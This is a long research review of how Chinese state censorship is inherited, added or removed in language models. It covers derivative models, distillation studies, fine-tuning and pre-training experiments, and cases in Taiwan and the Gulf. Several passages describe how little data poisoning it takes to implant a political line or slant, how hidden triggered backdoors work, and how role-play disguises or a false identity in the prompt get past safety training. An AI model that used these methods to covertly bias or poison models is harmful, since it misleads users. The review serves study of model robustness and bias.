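DeepSeek's distilled models learned from a censored teacher, while other derivative models start from Chinese weights and are trained further outside China. Ito and Takaguchi (2025), in *Exporting Ideologies via AI*, studied such models in Japan, where Qwen is popular because it handles Japanese well and its licence allows commercial use. By the end of July 2025 they had counted 19 Japanese models built on Qwen or DeepSeek, from six companies. Some appeared as "domestic base models" in projects run by Japan's economy ministry and a national research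 agency, and Ito and Takaguchi urge caution about that label.

The researchers tested 25 models: 17 Chinese ones (from Alibaba, Baichuan, DeepSeek and the Beijing institute that makes Aquila), four Japanese derivatives of Qwen, and four versions of Llama. The 300 questions came from a set that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published to help developers prepare for the state's security assessment. They cover subversion, damage to national security or image, and separatism. The researchers asked them in Chinese, capped each answer at 100 tokens, and searched the answers for stock phrases, counting those such as "I cannot answer" as refusals and those such as "as an AI language model" as reservations.

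| Models | Answers with a refusal or reservation |
|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models (average) | 40.7% |
| Japanese derivative A | 0% |
| Japanese derivative B | 0% |
| Japanese derivative C | 11.0% |
| Japanese derivative D | 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models (average) | 5.8% |

The average for the Japanese models, 11.7%, is not typical of any of them. Two showed no refusals, while model D refused or hedged almost as often as the average Chinese model.

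Some of D's refusals may have nothing to do with Chinese politics, because many of the questions ask for help with something harmful, such as using false information to stir up support for Uyghur independence. Llama 2 13B, an American model, refused or hedged on 21.3% of the questions, though the other three Llama models did so on 1.3% or less. The content of the answers is better evidence of Chinese influence, because ordinary safety training in Japan or America would not produce it. Asked the Uyghur question, D called the independence movement illegal and violent and said that it aimed to overthrow the Chinese government. Model C, asked about organising divisive activity in Taiwan, cited China's constitution and described Taiwan as an inseparable part of China.

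In translation, neither answer contains any of the phrases on the researchers' list, so the count probably missed both. The refusal rates are therefore a poor measure of how often the models repeat the official line. For A and B, Ito and Takaguchi also read individual answers and concluded that much of the political character had gone. A refusal rate of zero would be weaker evidence by itself, because a model with little training as an assistant may seldom apologise, whatever its political bias. Baichuan 7B, a Chinese model, also scored zero, and so did the original Llama 13B, which often gave answers that were not entirely relevant.

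The study does not say which version of Qwen each derivative came from, so it can't show how much each one changed. The Qwen versions' refusal rates ranged from 29.7% to 67%, so model D may have kept most of its original's refusals or only about half. The researchers also asked every question in Chinese, although the models' customers mostly write in Japanese. The Chinese question set leaves out Tiananmen and the names of Chinese leaders, which are among the subjects Chinese models censor most heavily.

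According to their developers, all four derivatives were further pre-trained on Japanese text, so this training alone can't explain why two lost their political character and two kept some of it. The difference could come from later fine-tuning, which developers often do but seldom describe in detail. Retraining a model for another purpose doesn't ensure that it will lose or keep its political character, so a company choosing a derivative has to test the model it intends to use.

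### Does censorship pass through unrelated text?

A company can also train another model on a Chinese model's outputs without using its weights. In July 2026 the San Francisco laboratory CTGT tested whether this passes on the Chinese model's censorship and shared the results with Semafor. CTGT trained a student model on data generated by DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared how the two models answered political questions. When asked whether China had detained Uyghurs in camps, DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence, while the student answered that evidence showed detention in "internment-type facilities".

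CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, explained the method on Hacker News, writing as cgorlla, in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship*. The student model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and the training data covered only finance. To measure censorship, CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and one about a comparable subject elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. A model with Chinese content rules should treat the two prompts differently, unlike one that avoids all sensitive history. Four LLM judges, from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with 96 human scores (*r* = 0.948).

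If *G* is a model's average difference in score between the China prompts and their twins, the censorship that a student inherits is

*G*(student after distillation) − *G*(student before distillation).

DeepSeek's model had a gap of 45.45 points on the core political pairs. Each distilled student's gap stayed within one point of what it was before distillation, so the student took on at most about 2% of the teacher's gap.

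The experiment is well designed for its narrow question, but several readers on Hacker News called the answer self-evident, since financial data contains no examples of political censorship to copy. Gorlla replied that most companies distil models for narrow tasks like this one, and that officials need evidence even for results that specialists expect. The result was uncertain beforehand because a student can sometimes pick up a teacher's behaviour from data that never mentions it, an effect known as subliminal learning. In the best-known demonstration, a teacher that liked owls wrote only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them came to like owls too. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same model family, and Gorlla expected no transfer here because DeepSeek V4 and GPT-OSS come from different families. CTGT plans to test a Chinese teacher with a student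 from the Qwen family next.

The small amount of training is a more serious limit. According to a reader who quoted CTGT's write-up, CTGT used 220 training prompts and kept 181 completions, compared with the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. Semafor notes that CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to carry over. CTGT also benefits from a reassuring result, since it sells distilled models to financial firms that hesitate to use anything of Chinese origin, though it says the models it ships do not use Chinese models.

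*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026), a blog post from the same month, suggests the opposite. Conmy had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 general prompts, chosen to resemble the training data of the open model OLMo 3. He then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small base model from Meta, on the answers. He tested the models on 90 questions from the test set of Casademunt and colleagues, measuring the share of documented facts that each model actively denied. Qwen denied about 44%. Llama denied about 1% before fine-tuning and about 35% after.

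Conmy then had another model flag examples that touched on sensitive Chinese subjects so that he could remove them, but it flagged only four of the 20,000. The denials must therefore have come mostly from examples it did not flag. Follow-up work by two other researchers suggests that more general political content may be responsible. When Conmy added 660 prompts about China with honest answers from one of Google's Gemma models, the rate of denial fell to about 5%.

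Some of the student's denials may come from ignorance, because a model with 3 billion parameters knows few details of recent Chinese history. Llama and Qwen have different origins, so subliminal learning in the usual sense should not apply. Conmy doesn't claim to know the mechanism and calls the post a starting point for other researchers. The result needs repeating with larger students and other teachers.

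Conmy's and CTGT's results may differ because the two students learned different amounts of their behaviour from their teachers. GPT-OSS had already learned from OpenAI how to respond to political questions, and a few hundred finance examples would have done little to change that. Llama-3.2-3B had not learned to act as an assistant, so it learned from Qwen how to answer questions of every kind, and apparently picked up Qwen's attitude to China too. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation.

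*Imprinting* (2026), which argues that distillation can shift a student's behaviour, trained students on answers to the same science questions from teachers that differed in whether they accepted or avoided harmful requests. It kept only questions that every teacher had answered correctly, and the training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The same design could test whether political censorship passes to students, with R1 and R1-1776 as the two teachers. If students of R1 censored more than students of R1-1776 after training on the same science questions, the difference would have to come from Perplexity's retraining, since the two teachers are otherwise the same model.

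Conmy had first tried Qwen's base model as the student but abandoned it because it was already quite censored. This conflicts with the blogger's report that the same base model describes Tiananmen accurately. The two may have prompted it differently, but Conmy also noticed that this model was much more likely than other base models to identify itself as Qwen, and he thinks Alibaba probably trained it further before release. A company that starts from a Chinese base model to avoid the chat model's politics may therefore not avoid them entirely.

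### A Chinese slant in an American model

Nous Research may have found another case of inheritance when it rejected Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as a helper for retraining Qwen. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, describes the model as the largest and most capable of its family. According to *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, Nous could only guess why the model leaned towards Chinese positions.

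Nemotron may have picked up its slant from training data written by Chinese open-weight models, which are attractive as teachers because they are capable and cheap to run. Conmy's experiment suggests that filtering Chinese subjects out of such data may not be enough to prevent this. But the slant could also have come from ordinary web text. Nous's remark is one company's observation about one model, and Nous was promoting an alternative. If other tests confirmed the remark, the case would be more worrying than the Japanese ones, because a customer who chose Nvidia's model to avoid a Chinese political slant would have no reason to test for one.

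### Chinese models in Western products

Like Airbnb and Uber Eats, the American company Cursor has a product built on a Chinese model. Cursor makes a coding assistant and built its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Semafor reports that it drew criticism for this in March 2026. Reports on these products do not say whether any of the three companies retrained the model on political subjects, so it is safest to assume that the original dispositions remain, except where the companies' other training changed them.

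The lack of decensoring hardly matters for many uses. For example, an Airbnb customer who wants a refund is unlikely to ask about Tiananmen. A model's political dispositions could matter more where they affect other work, and CrowdStrike's results on code suggest they might. Gorlla gives the example of a bank that asks a model to assess the risk in China's property sector, where an honest answer may require criticising Chinese policy. He says that firms in regulated industries are "stuck in paralysis" over whether to approve such models.

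How a model is hosted also affects the responses a company sees. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, blocked some of CTGT's test prompts, so CTGT had to run the weights itself. Another Hacker News user reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro discussed Tiananmen more than half the time after being told that it was Claude, an American model. This anecdote suggests that a product's hidden instructions can loosen the censorship without any change to the weights, even when the company wrote them for some other purpose.

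A company could avoid the problem by using a decensored release such as R1-1776 or MAI-DS-R1. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them, but API customers depend on the host to keep offering them. Both releases are versions of R1, however, and companies now build on much newer models. DeepSeek V4 Flash still censored heavily in CTGT's test, so a company that moves to it has to decensor it or wait for someone else to do so. A method that worked on an older model may also fail on a newer one, as the hobbyist's did on Qwen3.8.

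### The American argument over Chinese weights

American officials disagree about how to handle Chinese open-weight models. According to Gorlla, who has discussed his results with some of them, they worry less about a refusal to discuss Tiananmen than about the chance that widespread use could gradually shift Americans towards Beijing's worldview. The China Media Project, an American research organisation, has a similar concern about DeepSeek. It calls the model a "much more sophisticated propaganda tool than we all thought" and argues that it is meant to guide users in ways that serve China's strategic interests. This concern applies more to scripted answers than to refusals, because a refusal shows users that something is missing, while a fluent answer that takes the Party's side does not.

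Officials also fear hidden backdoors that could send users' data to China, but Semafor says nobody has produced solid evidence of one. Backdoors call for a different test from political slant, which shows up in a model's answers. A backdoor could be designed to stay inactive until a particular trigger occurs, so ordinary questioning might never reveal it.

Opponents of a ban reply that the weights are only a starting point. "These are raw materials. It's software," said Jane Horvath, a partner at the law firm Gibson Dunn, who thinks CTGT's research casts doubt on whether a ban makes sense. Semafor's reporter argued that the popularity of Chinese models does not mean Beijing can exploit it. He also pointed out that it is hard to assign a nationality to an American model distilled from a Chinese one that was itself distilled from an American one.

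CTGT's result supports using Chinese models as teachers for narrow tasks, but it is weak evidence about companies that deploy Qwen's weights directly. Those weights contain the political training, and whether they still produce official answers depends on how the company modified them. Horvath's comparison holds only if someone processes the raw material, and the Japanese derivatives show that processing for another purpose does not always remove the political training.

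Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports research in which two American models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A ban on Chinese weights would not change that. Conmy found a similar but much stronger effect in M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. M3 gave surprisingly honest answers in English but censored far more when he translated the same questions into Mandarin. An American company that tests such a model only in English could approve it without noticing that it gives Chinese-speaking customers the Chinese government's position.

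The effect on politics may be greater outside the United States. Chinese developers offer capable models at lower cost than their American rivals, which appeals to developing countries. Ito and Takaguchi expect countries with less technical capacity to be more exposed, because they have fewer companies able to find and remove an unwanted tendency. Their study covers only Japan, so it doesn't test this. Japan has such companies, but users of one of their models still got the answer that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China.

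## Experiments that add political content rules to a model

Models that inherit Chinese censorship from their starting weights or training data usually do so by accident, so nobody controls the amount. Naseh and colleagues deliberately added measured amounts of it to find out how little a developer would need.

### Thirty answers about Taiwan

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from Alibaba, to reason using an existing set of 1,000 worked examples. They mixed 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions about Taiwan into this set, each with the scripted answer R1 had given, and trained a separate model on each mixture for five passes through the data. They then asked each model 200 other Taiwan questions from the same collection and used GPT-4.1 to identify refusals and scripted answers.

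The model trained with 30 censored answers, 2.9% of its 1,030 training examples, censored its answers to 191 of the 200 questions (95.5%). With ten censored answers, or 1% of the examples, the rate was 82%. The censored answers are an even smaller share of the training text, because a worked reasoning example is much longer than a stock paragraph. If a reasoning example averages 4,000 tokens and a Taiwan question with its answer averages 200, which are rough guesses, the 30 questions and answers total 6,000 tokens out of about 4 million, or 0.15%.

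Naseh and colleagues also varied the kind of censored answer while keeping the number at ten.

| Ten censored answers in the training data | Held-out Taiwan questions censored |
|---|---|
| Scripted answers, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| Scripted answers, one from each of ten subtopics | 84.5% |
| The same refusal sentence every time | 98.5% |

Choosing more varied questions gained only five answers out of 200, which could be chance, while replacing the scripts with a refusal gained 33. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence is easier to memorise, which makes plain refusal the most efficient way to censor a subject. But a developer that serves the Chinese public can't rely on refusals, because the official test allows a model to refuse at most 5% of the questions it should answer.

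The censored answers did little harm to the model's performance in mathematics and science. The scores below include results on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original Qwen model) | 16.7% | 33.8% | 77.0% |
| 1,000 reasoning examples | 16.7% | 41.9% | 84.6% |
| The same, plus 1 censored answer | 10.0% | 41.9% | 81.0% |
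| The same, plus 30 censored answers | 20.0% | 43.4% | 81.2% |

On MATH-500, the mixture with no censored answers scored higher than all six that contained some. This was probably by chance, since the drop was as large with one censored answer as with 30. The AIME scores differ by only a few problems out of 30.

The censorship spread beyond Taiwan. The researchers also asked 200 questions from ten other sensitive categories, and the censorship rate there rose as they added more Taiwan answers, though less than it did for Taiwan. Frank's probes suggest that this may be because models seem to represent subjects that are sensitive in China as a single category. A model that learns to give scripted answers about Taiwan may then do the same for the other subjects. This would help a censor with a long list of subjects, but a developer who wanted only one rule would get others as well.

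Training on more censored answers also made the models more likely to answer questions about biology, chemistry and physics without any visible reasoning. Naseh and colleagues note that such answers are not necessarily wrong. R1's scripted answers come with empty reasoning, so the models learned from them to skip reasoning as well as to follow the Party line. A developer could probably avoid this by writing some reasoning for each scripted answer.

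The experiment's main weakness is that Qwen is a Chinese model. The researchers plot the censorship rate of the model trained on reasoning examples alone but do not state the number in their text. It must have been well below 95.5%, because the rate rose as they added censored answers. Still, Alibaba's post-training may already have taught the model the official position on Taiwan, and Frank's tests found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers in Chinese. If so, the 30 answers mainly taught the model when to give the official answers it already knew, and a model without that background might need more examples. Conmy's Llama student began to deny documented facts about China after training on Qwen's answers, but he used 20,000 examples and a different measure. Repeating the Taiwan experiment on a Llama or Gemma model would settle the question cheaply.

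### A stricter R1 from Huawei and Zhejiang University

In September 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei announced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version of the full-size R1 that it had developed with Zhejiang University. According to The Standard's *Chinas Huawei co develops DeepSeek model improves censoring*, DeepSeek had no apparent involvement. Because DeepSeek had published R1's weights, others could tighten the model's restrictions without its help, just as Perplexity had loosened them.

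Zhejiang University and Huawei's documentation, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架* ("DeepSeek-R1-Safe framework"), outlines their method. The developers wrote training examples in Chinese and English, based on Chinese and foreign laws and on "core values". The examples include reasoning about safety as well as safe replies, which may prevent the loss of reasoning that Naseh and colleagues saw. The developers fine-tuned R1 on these examples and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that meet a standard. They published the new weights but not the number of examples, so the project doesn't show how much data recensoring takes. Just running the model requires at least eight of Huawei's AI servers.

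Huawei reported that the model was "nearly 100% successful" against common harmful content, in which it included toxic speech, politically sensitive content and incitement to crime. Baptista reported for Reuters that success fell to 40% when the requests were disguised as role-play, invented scenarios or coded text. Huawei gave an overall success rate of 83%. If that is an average over all the test prompts, a little over a quarter of them were disguised.

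A user who disguised a request got past the training about six times in ten. Training on ordinary requests evidently taught the model to recognise them by their form as much as by their subject. Similarly, the original R1 answered nearly all the questions it normally censors when a prompt made it reason.

The near-100% figure can't show how well the political training worked, because Huawei combined politics with subjects that every developer restricts. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Rules*, counts 14 types of threat in the test. R1 also gave the official line on most sensitive questions before Huawei's training, so much of the success on politics may be DeepSeek's work. Huawei says the model's general abilities stayed within 1% of the original's on benchmarks. This is plausible because Perplexity and Naseh and colleagues reported similar results,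 but Huawei tested its own product.

Another team had used the name DeepSeek-R1-Safe six months earlier. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes safety training for R1 and all six of its distilled models. DeepSeek had built four of these on Qwen and two on Llama, an American model from Meta, and the team used the same procedure to fit all six to Chinese safety standards.

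### Moving American models left and right

Most experiments on Western models use American politics instead of a state's content rules. They are relevant to recensoring because they use the same technique, in which a researcher picks a political position, collects answers that express it and trains the model on them.

In early 2023, before the study in which he moved a model to chosen points on the political spectrum, Rozado built a right-leaning model to show that the left-leaning answers he had found in ChatGPT were not inevitable. He fine-tuned a GPT-3 model from OpenAI to favour conservative social views, low taxes and little regulation, as he explains in a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023). He collected right-leaning answers to political questions and had another OpenAI model rephrase them to enlarge the set. The final set had 5,282 pairs of prompts and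 answers, according to a passage quoted on the forum Scanalyst.

The Manhattan Institute's *The Perils of Political and Demographic Biases Embedded in AI Systems*, a brief on the project, puts the computing cost at $300 and reports that the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. Hosting the model for the public would have cost more than changing its politics, and Rozado could not afford it. OpenAI never published GPT-3's weights but let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, so changing a model's politics does not always require downloading it.

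Chen, He and colleagues (2024) did this more systematically in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They wrote a data set of instructions with answers that leaned left or right in American terms, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-7B on it. Both models took on the slant, and training on one political subject also changed their answers on others. GPT-3.5, the more capable model, was easier to shift. Slanted training data also became easier to produce. In *PoliTune* (2024), researchers had Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model, write it for whichever ideology they chose. A partisan developer avoids Perplexity's difficulty in finding accurate answers, because the answers only have to sound right to people who share the view.

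Researchers could also train models to take intermediate political positions. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained Phi-2, Mistral and Llama-3 on positions from the progressive left to the conservative right. The training tasks included ranking statements, filling gaps in party manifestos and answering questions on bills before Congress. Fine-tuning shifted the models' positions considerably, and explicitly instructing them to take a position added little further change.

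None of this shows that the political content of the data caused the shift, since any further training might change a model's answers somewhat. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) tests this by fine-tuning models on both neutral and politically loaded text for the same kind of task. In one comparison, training Google's Gemma on neutral text produced a change on the test's social scale that the researchers did not count as significant (p = 0.04). Training it on political text produced a highly significant change (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). P-values don't measure the size of a change, but the contrast suggests that the content mattered more than the act of training.

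### Narrow training with broad effects

Data that doesn't seem political may also change a model's politics. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics and answered each in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. The answers were dry, academic and defensible, and they passed content moderation. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set and asked the resulting models about subjects not in the training data, such as criminal justice, the environment and holiday plans. A language model scored the political lean of each response.

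The right-leaning economics data moved the models to the right on most other subjects, by 0.19 on average on the judge's scale, and the left-leaning version moved them to the left by 0.17. Answers to control questions with no political side, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, hardly changed. Graham and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced open questions with a choice between two answers, which needs no judge. Even 50 questions and answers about workplace policy, written like a consultant's advice, moved the model 0.15 to the left. A company could produce such a data set without meaning to change its chatbot's politics.

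Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics seems to have weakened the model's resistance to extreme requests of every kind, as well as moving its opinions. The researchers also scored how extreme the models' answers were, from 0 to 1, on 85 prompts that push towards hard-right views and 85 that push towards hard-left ones. This model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on the hard-right prompts and from 0.11 to 0.31 on the hard-left ones. OpenAI's safety training would normally make a model resist such prompts, and other researchers have found that almost any fine-tuning can erode that resistance.

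The effects were much weaker in Google's open-weight Gemma-3 12B. The right-leaning data produced a shift of 0.04, about a fifth of that in GPT-4.1, and the left-leaning data produced a shift of 0.09, about half of that in GPT-4.1. Mixing the economics answers with an equal amount of ordinary assistant data also weakened the effects, though unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two. The economics models' accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so a standard check of ability would not reveal the change.

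Graham and colleagues also offer a way to look for such effects before training. They put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, without changing its weights. This moved the model's answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, though usually by less on subjects outside economics. A developer decensoring a model could do the same before training it on 40,000 answers about Chinese repression, by putting a few of them in the prompt and checking whether the model became harsher about China in general. This test would miss some effects, because fine-tuning sometimes changed answers on subjects where the prompt had not.

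### State media in pre-training

The experiments described so far all change a model's behavior by fine-tuning it on questions and answers. A government can also influence models without access to their weights, by publishing text that developers later collect for pre-training. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this route in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, which includes a search for state-coordinated text in public training data, audits of commercial models and a controlled experiment.

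Researchers continued the pre-training of Llama-2-13b, Meta's 13-billion-parameter model, on one of three collections of text. These were news scripted by the Chinese state, unscripted articles from media it controls, and CulturaX, a general collection of web text. The companion page, *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*, reports the results for questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics. For each question, the researchers recorded whether the retrained model or a Llama 2 model that had only received instruction fine-tuning gave the answer more favourable to the government. If the extra training made no difference, the retrained model's answer would be more favourable half the time.

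After retraining on 6,400 scripted documents, the model was more favourable in roughly 80% of the comparisons. An answer can be slightly warmer about Xi Jinping and still be fair, so this doesn't mean that 80% of its answers were propaganda.

The other two collections also made the model more favourable, though less so. The extra pre-training on general web text is the better baseline, because it separates the effect of the scripted news from the effect of more training text of any kind. If *W* is the share of comparisons in which the retrained model is more favourable, the effect of the scripting is

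*W*(scripted news) − *W*(general web text),

which is smaller than the 30-point gap between 80% and an even split. General web text may have moved the model because ordinary Chinese-language pages already repeat a good deal of state media. Meta had also trained Llama 2 mostly on English, so a small amount of Chinese text could have had an unusually large influence on its answers in Chinese.

Part of the change carried over to other languages, especially those whose writing overlaps with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese. A developer who adds Chinese news to improve a model's Chinese could therefore also change its answers in Japanese.

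This experiment probably overstates how much 6,400 documents would matter in ordinary pre-training. Waight and colleagues added the documents to a finished model, so only the later fine-tuning could dilute them. In a normal run they would be scattered among hundreds of billions of words. However, real training data contains far more state media than that. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matches web data with 118 million articles from state media around the world. It finds that state media makes up a large share of web data in several languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur. The figure covers the outlets of many governments, so some of that text may not come from Chinese state media. But a developer who wants a model to speak Uyghur has few other sources, and the Chinese government wants to control the story about the Uyghurs more than about any other subject.

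### Comparing the data for adding and removing

The amounts of data in these experiments look tiny next to those that companies used to decensor R1 and Qwen.

| Who | What they changed | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | added censorship of Taiwan | Qwen2.5-7B | 30 answers among 1,000 others |
| Graham and colleagues | added an economic slant | GPT-4.1 | 200 answers |
| Rozado | added right-leaning views | GPT-3 | 5,282 pairs |
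| Waight and colleagues | added favourable views of China's government | Llama 2 13B | 6,400 documents |
| Perplexity | removed political censorship | DeepSeek R1 | 40,000 pairs |
| Microsoft | removed political censorship | DeepSeek R1 | about 350,000 examples |
| Nous Research | removed political censorship | Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 million tokens |

Perplexity used over 1,300 times as many examples as Naseh and colleagues, mostly because it covered more subjects. It had roughly 133 examples for each of about 300 topics, only four times the 30 that Naseh and colleagues used for Taiwan. Perplexity also trained in many languages, while the Taiwan experiment used only English.

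Naseh and colleagues increased the amount of training data in steps and measured the result each time, so their figure gives some indication of how much is needed. Perplexity and Microsoft did not look for the smallest amount that would work. Perplexity used 40,000 examples, but a tenth of that might have worked as well. Microsoft used 350,000 and seems to have removed little more censorship than Perplexity did, which suggests that both were well past the point where more data made a difference.

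There is still reason to expect that adding censorship takes less data than removing it, because a model can memorize one script or refusal sentence and use it for every question about Taiwan. Answering those questions properly requires different facts for each one, though some of these may already be in the weights, as they were in R1. The size of the model may also matter, but it is unclear in which direction. R1 has almost 100 times as many parameters as the Qwen model in the Taiwan experiment, which makes it more expensive to train, but training changed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 more easily than the smaller open models they were compared with.

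A fair comparison would add censorship to a model and remove it from the same model, on the same subject. A researcher could take the Qwen model that censored 191 of 200 Taiwan questions and train it on accurate answers about Taiwan, adding a few at a time, until it stopped censoring them. In the closest existing result, Conmy's student model denied far fewer facts about China when he added honest answers to its training data. But he trained it on all the examples together, so the honest answers mostly prevented the student from learning the habit, and it is unclear whether they would have removed it from a model that already had it.

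## Reports of Western models fitted to a state's content rules

The experiments show that a small amount of data can make a model follow a political line. There is much less evidence that anyone has done this to a Western model in a real product. That evidence is mostly company announcements, individual answers that users posted online, and claims by journalists' unnamed sources. None of the cases below includes censorship rates from before and after the change.

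A government or company can fit a Western model to local rules in three ways. It can download an open-weight model such as Llama and retrain it. It can ask the original developer to fine-tune a model for it, in which case the developer keeps the weights. Or it can put a filter between the model and the user. Retraining open weights is the best evidence on whether an outsider can rewrite a model's dispositions. Fine-tuning by the developer shows only that someone with full control of the model can do so. A filter changes what users see but not the model's dispositions.

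### A Taiwanese chatbot that named Xi Jinping as its leader

In October 2023 a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, put a trial chatbot, CKIP-Llama-2-7b, online and asked the public to test it. It gave the People's Republic of China's answers to basic questions about the country. The examples below come from Radio Free Asia's *Taiwanese AI taken down after it repeats Chinese government line* (2023) and Ting and Chung's *Local AI taken offline after China mix-up* (2023).

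| Subject of the question | Chatbot's answer | Taiwan's answer |
|---|---|---|
| National leader | Xi Jinping | Tsai Ing-wen, then president |
| National Day | 1 October | 10 October |
| National anthem | "March of the Volunteers" | "The Three Principles of the People" |
| Constitution | that of the People's Republic | that of the Republic of China |

Academia Sinica took the chatbot down on 9 October and told reporters that the model was a partial result of individual researchers' work, not an official product. The project aimed to improve Llama 2's handling of traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan, and to analyse people and events in the Ming and Qing dynasties. The researcher in charge said that the model was not designed for questions about the anthem or the constitution, and that such models are prone to "hallucinations". But random errors would not all have pointed to the same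 government, and Academia Sinica soon admitted that Chinese datasets had caused the answers, according to Taipei Times (2023).

It is less clear which Chinese data was responsible. The researcher had built the chatbot partly on Llama 2 and partly on Atom-7B, a version of Llama 2 that Chinese developers had trained further on Chinese text. The instruction data, used to train a model to hold a conversation, included a dataset called the Chinese Open Instruction Generalist. Academia Sinica's president, James Liao, said that the researcher had simply converted data from simplified to traditional characters, which changes the script of a text but not its content about Taiwan. Liberty Times reported that another Academia Sinica researcher, Lee Yuh-jye, blamed Chinese web content that had reached the chatbot through Llama 2 itself.

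One answer suggests that the instruction data was at least partly to blame. When asked who had made it, the chatbot named Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and gave 2023 as its birthday. Developers put such statements in chat training data so that a model can introduce itself, and such statements would be rare in ordinary web pages. The wrong National Day could have come from any of the three sources. Asking Llama 2, Atom-7B and the finished chatbot the same questions would show at which stage the answers changed.

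Academia Sinica was not trying to follow anyone's content rules, so its chatbot inherited these answers by accident, as the Japanese models built on Qwen did. The case is also only weak evidence that training can overwrite an existing disposition. Meta probably never taught Llama 2 which country's National Day to give when someone asks in Chinese, and most Chinese text on the internet gives 1 October, so the further training may have added an answer where the model had no settled one. Reporters from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times got an answer closer to a political position when they asked which country Taiwan belongs to, and the chatbot said "China" or "People's Republic of China". Nobody published a rate for any of these answers or tested how often the chatbot gave different ones.

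### Llama in China and the Gulf

Chinese developers began adapting Llama as soon as Meta released it. Shenzhen University's *The Linly project has released a Chinese LLaMA2 model* (2023) announced Chinese versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters in July 2023, the month Llama 2 came out. The same team had already adapted the first Llama and Falcon, a model from the United Arab Emirates. According to the model card for *Atom-7B*, the Llama Chinese Community (Llama中文社区) and the company AtomEcho continued pre-training Llama 2 on encyclopedias, books, blogs, news, official announcements and novels, and enlarged its vocabulary to 65,000 entries so that it could process Chinese faster.

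Both teams said they wanted to improve the models' Chinese, and neither reported testing the models' politics. The training probably had some political effect, since Atom-7B was trained on news and announcements that resemble the state news Waight and colleagues used to make Llama 2 more favourable to China's government.

China requires a public service built on another company's model to use one on file with the regulator. This rule later made Llama a poor foundation for such services. It doesn't stop a university from adapting Llama for research, and it seems to leave open whether a company could retrain Llama so heavily that the regulator would accept the result as the company's own model.

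Computer Weekly's *Autocratic UAE gets democratic artificial intelligence* reported that governments across the Middle East and Asia were running Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on their own hardware because data rules prevented them from using OpenAI or Anthropic services hosted abroad. They could therefore retrain these models without telling anyone.

Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is the best-known Gulf model with Western origins. In 2024 researchers at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, described versions made by enlarging Llama 2's vocabulary and continuing its pre-training on Arabic and English text. They also trained a version from scratch, so not every ALLaM model descends from Llama. The published results mainly concern language skills and general knowledge, and a model could score well on those whether or not it would criticise the Saudi royal family. ALLaM shows that a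 state agency can retrain an American model, but it is not evidence that the agency changed the model's political answers.

### A ChatGPT for the government of the UAE

OpenAI does not publish the weights of ChatGPT's models, so a government that wants a version with its own political line needs the company's cooperation. Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working on such a version with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the country's president.

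OpenAI officials told Albergotti that they were designing the fine-tuned version for the UAE government's use. People he did not name said that the model would accommodate the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. This is the most important claim, but it rests on one unnamed person and concerns what the UAE wanted, not what OpenAI had agreed to. In February 2026 the parties were still working out the details, so there was no finished model to test.

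Albergotti writes that OpenAI adds "new layers" to a model through post-training because retraining it would cost too much. The phrase may loosely describe ordinary fine-tuning, or it may mean adapters like the one in the BigBubba project. With adapters, OpenAI could keep one main model and attach a different small set of weights for each country.

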